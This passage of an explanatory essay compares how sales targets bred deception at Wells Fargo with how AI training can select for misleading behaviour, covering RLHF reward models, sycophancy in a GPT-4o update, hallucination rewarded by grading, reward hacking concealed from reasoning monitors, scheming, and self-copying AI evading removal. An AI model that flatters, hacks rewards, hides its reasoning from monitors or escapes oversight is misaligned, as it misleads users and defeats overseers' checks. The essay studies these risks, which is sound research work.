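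The best evidence that staff responded consciously to sales targets is what happened each January, when the bank raised its daily targets for a campaign called Jump into January. From 2008 onwards, the share of new accounts with a deposit was always lower in January than in the average month. Most of the January staff had also worked there in December, so turnover can't explain such a brief dip. An account without a deposit isn't necessarily a false one, but the dip shows how quickly the same people changed what they sold when the targets rose.

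In principle, lowering sales targets should help to separate the two explanations, because deliberate gaming should fade faster than a practice that spread by selection. The bank lowered its targets slightly in 2013. The share of new accounts with a deposit rose from under 80 per cent in 2012 to over 95 per cent by 2016, and allegations of misconduct fell by about a third between the end of 2013 and early 2016.

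The improvement took long enough that either changes in employees' behaviour or staff turnover could explain it. If 35 per cent of employees left each year, only about a quarter of the original staff would remain after three years. The bank also watched its branches more closely after the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the problem in 2013. The record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changed behaviour and how much from turnover.

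### Salespeople who time their deals

Studies of ordinary sales work can better isolate conscious responses to incentives. Many firms pay a higher rate of commission once a salesperson's sales for the period pass a threshold. Suppose a saleswoman earns 5 per cent on her first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10 per cent on anything above that. If she closes one $1 million deal in each of two quarters, she earns $100,000. If she persuades the second customer to sign in the first quarter by offering a 10 per cent discount, she earns $50,000 on the first deal and $90,000 on the second. Her employer gives up $100,000 of revenue and pays her $40,000 more in commission.

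In a 2014 study, Ian Larkin found that salespeople at a large maker of business software agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would bring them more commission. He estimated that the mispricing cost the firm 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue. The discounts changed with the salespeople's incentives from one quarter to the next, which suggests choice rather than a gradual change in who worked there.

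In 1998, Paul Oyer found a related pattern among manufacturers. Firms end their fiscal years in different months, so he could separate the effects of the fiscal year from those of the season. Sales tended to be higher at the end of a firm's fiscal year and lower at the beginning than in the middle. One would expect this if managers and salespeople worked towards annual quotas and bonuses, partly by bringing sales forward. A firm's total sales can't show who brought a particular deal forward or whether they intended to mislead anyone.

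### Gaming the employer and deceiving customers

Larkin's salespeople were gaming a pay scheme, but they were not deceiving their customers, who knew what they were buying and paid less for it. They may have misled their employer if it mistook a good quarter for a rise in demand. But an employer could also know what was happening and keep the scheme because the alternatives seemed worse.

At Wells Fargo, employees gamed the targets by deceiving customers. The bank rewarded them because it mistakenly counted false accounts as sales. An unauthorised account usually lasted only until the customer found out about it, so some employees altered the customer's contact details. Selling an account to a customer who reluctantly agreed to open it was also gaming, but it deceived the customer only if the banker gave a false reason for needing the account.

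Investors also relied on the number of products per household, which they took as a sign that customers wanted what the bank sold. In 2015 the bank began describing these as products "used" by customers, but its executives later recognised that as many as a tenth of them had gone unused for a year. Outright false accounts inflated the figure much less. Consultants calculated that removing the unfunded and suspect accounts would have lowered it by at most 0.04, from about 6. Most of the misleading impression therefore came from real accounts that customers did not use.

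### Which claim the cases support

Wells Fargo closely fits the conditions of the regularity claim. The bank rewarded employees when it mistook false accounts for sales, and it investigated only a tiny fraction of suspicious activity. Deception was common in regions where managers pressed hardest for sales. The internal investigator's 2004 document also mentioned two other banks that dismissed far fewer people for sales gaming after changing their incentives. In schools, teachers also cheated more where the stakes were highest.

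The evidence is biased because investigators examine institutions where something has gone wrong. Russ Anderson told American Banker that Wells Fargo was no worse than other banks, and that 5,300 dismissals over five years came to less than one per branch per year. But dismissals are a poor measure of misconduct when most red flags go unexamined. If she is right about other banks, similar incentives had similar results elsewhere, which would strengthen the regularity claim. The cases support a link between these conditions and deception, but they are weaker evidence that selection was the cause, because people can anticipate a reward and act to get it.

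These cases are even weaker as evidence of deception without intent. The forgers at Wells Fargo and the teachers in Atlanta who changed answers knew they were misleading people. Coaching for tests can mislead without anyone lying, but it is also mostly a conscious response to incentives.

Individual intentions explain why a banker at Wells Fargo forged a signature, but not why similar forgeries kept appearing for 14 years in branches where most of the staff had changed. The bank dismissed about a thousand people a year for misconduct, and others continued it. Selection can also act on tricks that people invent on purpose. The Price equation applies to them in the same way as to mutations, provided that others inherit or copy them. The tricks that lasted at Wells Fargo were those that earned credit for a sale and escaped notice, and nobody had to choose that outcome for the bank as a whole.

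This reply accounts for the overall pattern and helps explain why dismissing individuals achieved so little while the targets remained. It is weaker on the deception itself, because each forged account still needed someone who understood what the customer and the bank would believe. Without such people, there might have been no forgeries for the rankings to reward. The closest to an exception is the bankers' claim that debit cards "came with" an account, but the investigators did not report how many of the bankers who said this believed it.

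## How does AI training resemble selection for deception?

The forgers at Wells Fargo knew they were misleading people, but an AI model may give misleading answers without understanding that they mislead. During training, a language model answers many questions. Developers score the answers and adjust the model to give more answers like those that scored well. If some answers scored well because they misled whoever judged them, this adjustment makes misleading answers more common, even if nobody wants that.

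### Training from human ratings

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and comes to do more of whatever earns a high score. The scores can come from people's judgements.

1. The AI model writes two or more answers to the same question.
2. A rater reads them and picks the better one.
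3. Developers train a second program, the learned scorer, to predict raters' choices, because people are too slow to judge all the answers that training needs.
4. The AI model writes many new answers, and the learned scorer gives each one a score.
5. An algorithm adjusts the AI model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Steps 4 and 5 then repeat many times.

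The learned scorer usually assumes that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(sA − sB))

where sA and sB are the two answers' scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 0.3 gives 57 per cent. Developers look for the scores that best fit the choices raters actually made, so the scorer learns the raters' mistakes along with their good judgement. If raters tend to prefer a confident answer whose error they haven't noticed, the scorer will favour such answers too.

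For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic check instead, such as running tests on the code. The receiver is then software, as it was for Ofria's digital organisms.

### How a convincing wrong answer spreads

In the simplest case, there is one question with a fixed list of possible answers, and training can change the probability of each answer separately. One step of training then changes an answer's probability from p to

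p′ = p × e^(ηs) / Z

where s is the answer's score, η is the step size, and Z is the sum of p × e^(ηs) over all the answers, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Models of natural selection have the same form. A variant's share of the next generation is its present share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness, so e^(ηs) does the work of fitness here.

Suppose an AI model doesn't know the answer to a question. It says "I don't know" 90 per cent of the time, which scores 0.3, and gives a convincing wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, which scores 0.6. With a step size of 1, each training step multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^0.3, or about 1.35. The wrong answer's share rises to 13 per cent after one step, 33 per cent after five and about 69 per cent after ten. By the learned scorer's formula, a lead of 0.3 means raters prefer the wrong answer only 57 per cent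 of the time, so a slight but consistent preference is enough to make it the model's most common response.

Even a wrong answer that began at one in a thousand would be in the majority after 24 steps. But one that began at zero would stay at zero, just as the dark peppered moth couldn't spread before the mutation appeared. If the raters caught the error often enough to lower its score to 0.2, the wrong answer's share would fall from 10 to about 4 per cent in ten steps.

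Developers usually also penalise an AI model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, the best compromise between score and penalty makes each answer's probability proportional to p × e^(s/β), where p is the answer's starting probability and s is its score. With β at 0.1, the wrong answer again ends up at 69 per cent, but more training would not push it higher.

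In real training, a change in an AI model's weights that makes one answer more likely also affects many others, because the model has no list of answers with separate probabilities. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out that only some reinforcement learning methods take the form of the replicator equation, a standard equation for selection. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a "replicator-like" equation for language models trained with automatic checks. Its analysis implies that an AI model will tend to drop a correct but difficult way of solving problems in favour of easier ones.

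### The Price equation in AI training

The Price equation doesn't depend on the simple case. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for training by treating every pair of a question and an answer as a member of a population. A training step multiplies the probability of each pair by some factor ω, which takes the place of fitness and always averages 1. If z measures a trait of the answer, such as whether it flatters the user, then

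Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z)

The transmission term is zero because an answer is equally flattering whichever version of the AI model gives it. In the example above, the first step multiplies the wrong answer's probability by 1.30, raising it from 10 to 13 per cent. The covariance equals this rise, 0.03.

A trait can therefore spread even if the scoring doesn't refer to it, as long as it tends to occur in answers that score well. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They tested it on a language model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The model answered multiple-choice sums, each with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and its score depended only on whether its answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were right, from 10 to 90 per cent, and trained the model three times at each level, on 1,600 questions each time. They then asked 512 new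 questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint from one wrong option to another changed the answers.

After training on hints that were right at least half the time, the AI model followed almost every wrong hint. If the hints had been right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or if there had been no hints, changing the hint made almost no difference. The Price equation accounted for the change with an error of less than 0.033 at the end of training. The equation is true by definition once one knows how each probability changed, so this close fit is less impressive than it sounds. Soubki and colleagues call the equation a form of accounting that can't forecast where training will lead.

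The AI model didn't need to plan anything to pick up this habit. The habit isn't functional deception either, because it spread as a result of the hints being useful, just as the simulated robots first learned to follow blue light because it led to food. A user might mistake the model's agreement for independent support for a guess, but that mistake played no part in training. That mistake would have mattered if raters had scored the answers and given higher marks to those that agreed with them.

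### The behavioral selection model

An AI model's answers don't show what inside it produced them. In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the "behavioral selection model" as a way of thinking about this. Its units are "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI model that influence its behaviour. One example is a circuit that makes a robot reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. If picking up rubbish earns a high score, training strengthens the circuit. To predict which patterns will last, one asks what behaviour each would cause and how much that behaviour would help the pattern survive training.

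Suppose an AI model writes computer programs, and its score is the number of tests its code passes plus a rating from a learned scorer. Some of the tests are faulty. A pattern that aims only at correct code will do well, but one that also satisfies the faulty tests and pleases the scorer will do better. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of pattern that could get the highest possible score:

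- Fitness-seekers aim at a high score, or at being kept, for its own sake.
- Schemers want something else in the long run, such as power, and seek high scores because AI models that score well stay in use.
- Kludges are patchworks of narrower habits, such as writing code that returns exactly what a test expects, or praising the user. Each habit tends to score well where it applies.

Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges could all behave identically in training, so scores can't be used to distinguish them. Fitness-seekers and schemers plan, in the sense that they choose actions for their expected results. A kludge can mislead without planning, as an orchid does. The selection model therefore gives a reason to expect misleading behaviour wherever it raises scores, but it doesn't show whether that behaviour would be intentional.

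Mallen and Shlegeris also think that much depends on the starting point. Many AI models probably finish training without learning tricks that would have scored well, because they never happened to try them. Testing before release adds another round of selection, because developers discard AI models that visibly misbehave. This favours models that behave well, but also those that only appear to. Mallen has since stressed that their model of selection leaves out the conclusions an AI system might reach by reflecting on its own aims, which could matter more than selection.

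So far this argument is a prediction, with no measurements to support it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Shlegeris co-wrote, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common.

### The comparison with camouflage

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares AI models under evaluation to prey under attack. A moth is the colour of bark because birds overlooked its bark-coloured ancestors. It doesn't know that it is hiding. Ferrara argues that training similarly reinforces whatever improves an AI model's results and escapes the evaluator's notice. Training should also reinforce the ability to recognise an evaluation, because answers adapted to the situation score better than answers that ignore it. None of this requires the AI model to have intentions or a wish to survive.

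Ferrara calls this a likeness of structure. It does not mean that AI models have biological fitness or mental states, and Ferrara leaves it to later work to explain how training would produce such behaviour in a particular system. The comparison is persuasive within these limits, but it assumes that evaluators' mistakes account for the higher scores. Majerus had to establish the equivalent for moths by experiment, and an analogy can't establish it for AI.

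The resemblance seems weaker when it comes to recognising evaluations. Ofria's organisms benefited from telling the test apart from ordinary life because they copied themselves in ordinary life. If an AI model changes only in response to answers that somebody scores, training doesn't directly reward it for behaving differently when nobody is scoring. Training might still reward it for telling one kind of scorer from another. Developers also choose what to reward, as animal breeders do, whereas a bird looking for food doesn't choose which traits to favour.

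### Raters misled after training

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave language models standard training from human feedback on two tasks. In one, the model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote computer programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer or program was correct, and the researchers compared their judgments with the true answers.

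Training made the AI models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers to questions that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points, and the share of faulty programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. After training, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass people's simple tests.

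Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with a reward given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, approval did not keep pace because the AI model had no reason to improve its explanations, and people often said they were unsure. The comparison with the original training suggests that the persuasive errors came from flaws in the scoring rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

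This is close to a textbook case of functional deception, because the misleading style became more common when it earned rewards for wrong answers. This can happen without planning. If an AI model produces many arguments, and those with invented evidence score better, it will come to invent more evidence, whether or not it represents what a rater believes. But the result doesn't rule out planning, since the researchers measured only the answers, not the process that produced them. The AI models were small even for 2024, and the raters were in a hurry. With more time or better tools, the raters would have caught more errors, and in the worked example, catching more errors makes the wrong answer become less common instead of more common.

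### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Something similar happened outside the laboratory in April 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the AI model that most users of its chatbot ChatGPT relied on. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they suggested. OpenAI said that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

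In its explanation, OpenAI said it had added new scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new scores had weakened the influence of its main ones, which had been limiting flattery. Results were good on its standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and went ahead with the release.

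The AI model didn't need a plan to win users over, because their thumbs-up clicks were enough to make flattery more common. It is harder to say whether the flattery was functional deception. One user may believe that a poor business plan is brilliant because the model said so, and give a thumbs-up because of that mistake. Another may see through the praise but enjoy it anyway. OpenAI's account doesn't distinguish between these cases. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so the thumbs-up data may not have been the only cause.

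OpenAI was able to withdraw the update within days because its flattery was so crude that users noticed it and complained publicly. A model that flattered people a little less might have stayed in use much longer.

### Tests that reward guessing

A language model sometimes states a falsehood confidently, which AI researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that the usual way of grading AI models helps hallucination persist. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Students guess on exams marked this way, and a model also scores better by guessing. If it is only 20 per cent sure of a date, it gets 0.2 points on average for a guess and none for "I don't know".

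Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that nearly all gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its own models on a test of short factual questions.

| AI model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by right answers puts the older AI model first, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

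The proposed remedy is to tell the AI model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 75 per cent sure, and to deduct points for wrong answers to match that threshold. If a right answer earns 1 point and the threshold is t, a wrong answer should lose t / (1 − t) points. At 75 per cent the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right would lose 2.2 points on average. A bird deciding whether to attack a striped insect faces the same calculation.

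An AI model can acquire the habit of guessing without planning to, and without any error in the grading, which identifies wrong answers correctly but doesn't punish them. Guessing is therefore gaming at first, because it raises the number of right answers without making the model more reliable. It misleads users later, when they take a confident guess for knowledge, and it becomes functional deception if their trust also feeds back into training, for example through ratings. Kalai and colleagues trace the first hallucinations to an earlier stage, in which the model learns to predict text, so on their account grading explains why the habit persists more than how it began.

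The argument is mathematical, and the comparison of the two OpenAI models only illustrates it, since they differ in many other ways. The argument implies that if developers changed the grading, confident errors should become less common, even with no increase in the models' knowledge.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

In the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, an AI model's score doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to its answers. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University studied language models that were judged only by an audience's reaction. The models wrote sales pitches for products, speeches for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another language model played members of the public, who compared competing texts and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning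 texts.

| Task | Gain in success | Misleading content |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning votes | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Winning attention | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The AI models became more misleading even though they were instructed to stick to the truth. This procedure is about as close to natural selection as AI training gets, because the next version of each model learned from the texts that won. A sales pitch that exaggerated a product's merits could spread this way without the model forming any view of what customers would believe.

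One of El and Zou's two training methods leaves more room for doubt about whether the deception was unintended, because it also taught the AI model to predict what the audience would think about each text. Anticipating an audience's thoughts is part of intentional deception, though a writer can do it without wanting to mislead anyone. Misleading content increased along with success, but that doesn't establish that the false claims won people over. A bolder style might appeal to an audience and also happen to contain more false claims. Training that favored the style would then increase the false claims too, even if they didn't help persuade anyone.

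An increase of 188.6 per cent means nearly three times as much disinformation as before, but that may still be a small share of posts if there was little to begin with. Other language models both played the audience and identified the misleading passages. The simulated customers could not return a product or warn their friends, as real ones can.

### When written reasoning becomes a target

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for problems such as reward hacking. Reward hacking means gaming a score, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests without doing the job. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions such a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning the shortcut while still taking it.

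Google analysed an existing small run, not part of any product, to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning itself (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the answers that usually accompany hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

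Anyone counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was probably growing. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the scoring, the AI model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. But one pair of runs is weak evidence, and features associated with hacking measure it only indirectly.

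If reasoning that mentioned a hack scored lower than reasoning that led to the same hack without mentioning it, training would have made the silent kind more common, without the AI model having to decide to hide anything. For a reader who drew no conclusion from the silence, the model was withholding information, like the simulated robots that came to emit less blue light near food. A reader who took the silence to mean that there was no hack would be wrong, and if the scoring program made the same mistake, that mistake allowed the silent hacks to spread.

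Cloud (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, reports a similar effect in experiments with AI models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters. The models lost points whenever a monitor that made systematic errors flagged an answer as reward hacking, and they learned to hack in ways the monitor missed. Cloud instead leaves the scores unchanged and confines whatever the model learns from flagged answers to a separate set of weights, which the developers later delete. Avoiding the monitor then no longer raises the model's score, and removing the extra weights reduced or stopped the hacking.

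Developers seem to be making progress against reward hacking. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such a result is less trustworthy if the developers trained against the same signs of cheating that the testers looked for.

### Tuning an AI model for a leaderboard

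Selection also acts on whole AI models, because developers and customers prefer those with high scores on public tests called benchmarks. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it does well on a benchmark is much like a teacher who knows roughly what will be on the exam. Only some of the improvement will carry over to other work.

LMArena is a popular benchmark on which visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the one they like better. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick, labelled "experimental", which briefly ranked second among the language models on the site. Meta released a different version to the public. According to Ferrara, LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted the site's rules as LMArena expected, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and revised its policy.

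When LMArena later added the public version of Maverick, it ranked far lower than the version tested earlier. In schools, researchers exposed coaching by giving the same pupils a second test, whereas here the test stayed the same and the AI model changed. The episode is therefore less like coaching a class than like sending a specially prepared pupil to sit the exam for the class. Meta's announcement did mention in small print that it had optimised the tested version for conversation, which makes it harder to say that the company set out to deceive anyone. Meta's staff did any planning involved, and the AI model only had to be one that voters liked.

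Repeated selection by test score could have the same effect without a special version. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of AI models, each with a set of "beliefs". Each belief had two numbers, one for how good it looked on a test and one for how much good it really did. Models with higher test scores were more likely to become parents of the next generation, by the same exponential rule as in the worked example. A belief counted as deceptive if it looked good and did harm.

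When the two numbers were unrelated, a quarter of possible beliefs were deceptive, but after selection the share was about 35 per cent. When the numbers matched perfectly, no beliefs were deceptive. Stricter selection changed the speed of the process much more than its outcome. In another version, Eicher drew 10 per cent of the beliefs from a deliberately deceptive group, and about 32 per cent ended up deceptive. The real rise was probably smaller, because the final count also includes harmful beliefs from a supposedly neutral group.

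These beliefs are pairs of numbers, so they can't plan or intend anything. Eicher also included the deceptive ones from the start, which leaves open how often real training would produce them. In the most elaborate version, deception fell significantly only when the tests kept changing and the evaluators also got better at telling real value from apparent value.

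## Where do the comparisons with AI training break down?

The evaluators in Eicher's simulation could change their tests and get better at spotting harm, and so can AI developers. A bird hunting moths, by contrast, has no plan for what moths should become. AI training also differs from natural selection in how it makes changes and in what it starts from. Unlike people who work in a school or a bank, an AI model isn't paid. Some of these differences make deception less likely and others make it more likely.

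### Who does the selecting

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will shape AI systems as companies compete. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, set out in 1970: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, because there are many of them, people prefer some to others, and new ones copy features of old ones. Hendrycks also said that natural selection typically produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between animals that can return favours, and he doubted that these would apply to AI systems far more capable than people.

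In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed them. Boudry and Friederich regard AI systems as domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. They add that a domesticated AI system need not be safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

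They also consider whether a clever AI system might work out what its developers want and hide its selfish aims. They reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the story can't explain how selfishness evolves. This is a good answer about scheming, but it doesn't apply to functional deception, which needs no motive.

The dispute widened in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, an article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of programs that write code, uses a language model to modify one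 of them, and tests the new version on benchmarks. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding because people chose the benchmarks.

Müller and his co-authors object that developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might affect how easy the systems are to control, whereas farmers select animals for traits that don't, such as coat colour or the taste of milk. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program succeeds by winning games, not by persuading anyone. If an AI model is scored on people's approval, greater ability can help it persuade them as well as give correct answers.

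The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Anyone can modify an AI model whose developer has published its weights, and the people who adapt it may want it to hold users' attention or get past filters. Boudry points out that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred plants and animals without a central plan, and that their varied tastes favoured different traits. Varied tastes are less of a safeguard against deception, because people with different aims can make the same mistakes. If nearly everyone trusts a confident answer, people adapting models for different purposes will all favour confidence.

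Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and a bird looking for moths has the same limitation. Unlike the bird, a developer can value honesty for its own sake and design new tests for it, which should make deception less likely than in nature. Developers have less of an advantage over managers, who also select on purpose and often want honest staff. A developer's mistake can also have much larger effects than a bird's, which spares one moth, because the developer may release the AI model to millions of people.

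### Whether retraining removes deception

PNAS published a short letter from Boudry in July 2026, together with a reply. In the longer version of his argument, Boudry says that deception seems to reduce an AI model's fitness, because developers respond to it by retraining the model. He cites an analyst who found that newer models score better on tests of alignment, meaning how well they do what people want. Scores would rise if retraining worked, but they would also rise if models had become better at passing the tests.

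Retraining can remove only the deception that developers detect. Suppose an AI model gives 100 misleading answers a day, half of them crude and half subtle, and checks catch 90 per cent of the crude ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. If each round of retraining removes the share of each kind that the checks catch, the first round leaves 5 crude and 45 subtle misleading answers a day.

| Rounds of retraining | Crude answers | Subtle answers | Answers the checks catch |
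|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 5 | 45 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 36.5 | 3.7 |

After three rounds, the number of misleading answers caught has fallen by 93 per cent, but the actual number has fallen by only 64 per cent. Retraining has helped, though less than the developers would think. If subtle answers also become 20 per cent more common between rounds because raters reward them, their number grows by 8 per cent a round despite the retraining (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08).

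Real retraining could do better than this, because teaching an AI model not to mislead in crude ways might make it more honest in general. It could also do worse, by teaching the model to avoid whatever the checks detect. In Eicher's simulation, better evaluators alone reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points, but the AI models' test scores fell. Adding both mutation and tests that changed over time roughly doubled the reduction and left the scores about the same. When only the tests changed, the AI models did less real good.

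Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeding can go wrong because evaluators judge AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. For example, if an AI model seriously misleads people once in 100,000 answers, a test with 10,000 questions has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. Over 100 million answers, the model would seriously mislead people about 1,000 times.

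In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers may be able to see only the surface, but adds that breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. This is true, but breeders also lived with their animals. A dog that bites usually does so in front of someone who can decide not to breed from it. AI developers have to judge from a small sample of what a model will do, and they may not be able to easily check the answers that matter most.

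Both sides agree that an ecosystem of AI systems copying themselves without supervision would be dangerous. Nobody would be selecting the systems for honesty, and attempts to remove the copies would favour those that escaped notice, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, some by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say this copying isn't yet a result of evolution but could allow evolution to begin. Boudry expects defenders would adapt too, as they have with computer viruses.

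Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest judging whether a system is approaching this point by checking whether it can copy itself, whether its memories or instructions persist in those copies, whether it can modify them, whether anything rewards some versions over others, and whether it can access outside tools and computers. They add that deception matters more if deceptive versions can persist and combine across different uses. Domestication is no guarantee against this. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated species that returned to the wild, describes domestication as a process that people have sometimes been unable to keep from reversing.

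### Gradients and mutations

Mutations occur whether or not they would help, and they persist until selection or chance removes them. Training, by contrast, usually adjusts a single network. An algorithm estimates how a slight increase in each weight would change the expected score. Together, these estimates are called the gradient, and the algorithm uses them to move all the weights a little in the direction that should raise the score.

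Suppose again that an AI model scores 0.3 for admitting ignorance and 0.6 for a convincing wrong answer. A single weight w determines the probability of the wrong answer, p = 1 / (1 + e^−w). The expected score is then 0.3 + 0.3p, and the rate at which it rises as w increases is

0.3 × p × (1 − p)

This is 0.027 if the AI model gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, 0.0003 if it does so once in a thousand times, and zero if it never does. The same expression is the covariance between the score and giving the wrong answer, as in the Price equation. A gradient, like selection, therefore cannot reward an answer that never occurs.

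Once misleading answers occur, training can refine them faster than evolution could. It adjusts billions of weights together, whereas an evolving population has to wait for useful mutations and loses many of them to chance. But training is no better than evolution at finding a complicated trick that works only when every part is in place, because each small step has to raise the score.

AI training has no population of competing individuals, which removes one source of deception. Simulated robots evolved to mislead others with their lights when they were unrelated and competed as individuals, but not when the members of a colony were clones. An AI model's answers all come from the same weights, so no answer gains descendants at another's expense. But the cloned robots were honest with one another because they were both senders and receivers. A human rater is outside the network, so the model's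 shared weights don't protect the rater from being misled.

Copying an AI model also preserves everything it has learned. A dog that learns to limp for attention doesn't pass the trick on to its puppies, but every copy of a model that has learned to flatter people will flatter them too. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of the *Evolvable AI* authors works, adds that evolving AI systems could improve themselves by design instead of relying on random mutations. Where misleading people is rewarded, deception is therefore likely to develop faster in AI than in nature. Firms are more like AI in this respect, because recruits can learn tricks from colleagues, though they rarely copy them so exactly.

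### Imitation as a rival explanation

A language model learns from many examples of deception, in text by people who sometimes lie on purpose and in stories about people who do, so it can write misleading text before anyone scores its answers. The ancestors of a deceptive orchid had no examples to copy. Deception is therefore more likely to arise in AI training than in nature, where a suitable mutation may take a long time to appear.

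Another explanation for misleading answers is that language models are good at continuing a story, which Boudry thinks is the main reason they appear to deceive. Given a scene about a rogue AI system, a language model writes what such a system might say, and given a romance it writes declarations of love. On this view, the misleading words appear because they fit the text so far. They would be functional deception only if they also persisted because they misled someone.

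We can test whether an AI model's misleading answers come from imitating people or from selection by comparing the model before and after training. If the model is only imitating people, the misleading answers should be present before training and depend on the kind of text it is continuing. If training selects them, they should become more common when they earn higher scores and less common when they no longer do. In Jiaxin Wen's experiment with hurried raters, they became more common, as expected under selection. The first invented evidence may still have come from imitation, with training then making it more common.

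Boudry says that a truly Darwinian account would need deceptive AI systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations. This would be necessary to show that AI systems evolve as species do. Functional deception requires less, since a single training run can keep a habit because it misleads.

Imitation is even more of a problem for claims about intent. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. The best-known sceptical result came from the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences in sign language. After studying videos of the lessons, he concluded that Nim was often repeating signs his teachers had just made.

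Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to their animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They see similar risks in research on scheming. A striking transcript in which an AI model lies is an anecdote, like a story about a clever chimpanzee. To learn what caused the lie, researchers need to know how often the model lies and whether it still does so when they change its instructions or remove any reason to lie.

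This criticism weakens claims that AI models intend to deceive, but it doesn't show that they can't have that intent. It has less force against claims of functional deception, which don't depend on intent. Those claims still need a comparison, such as the same training except that misleading answers aren't rewarded.

### AI agents that call deception a strategy

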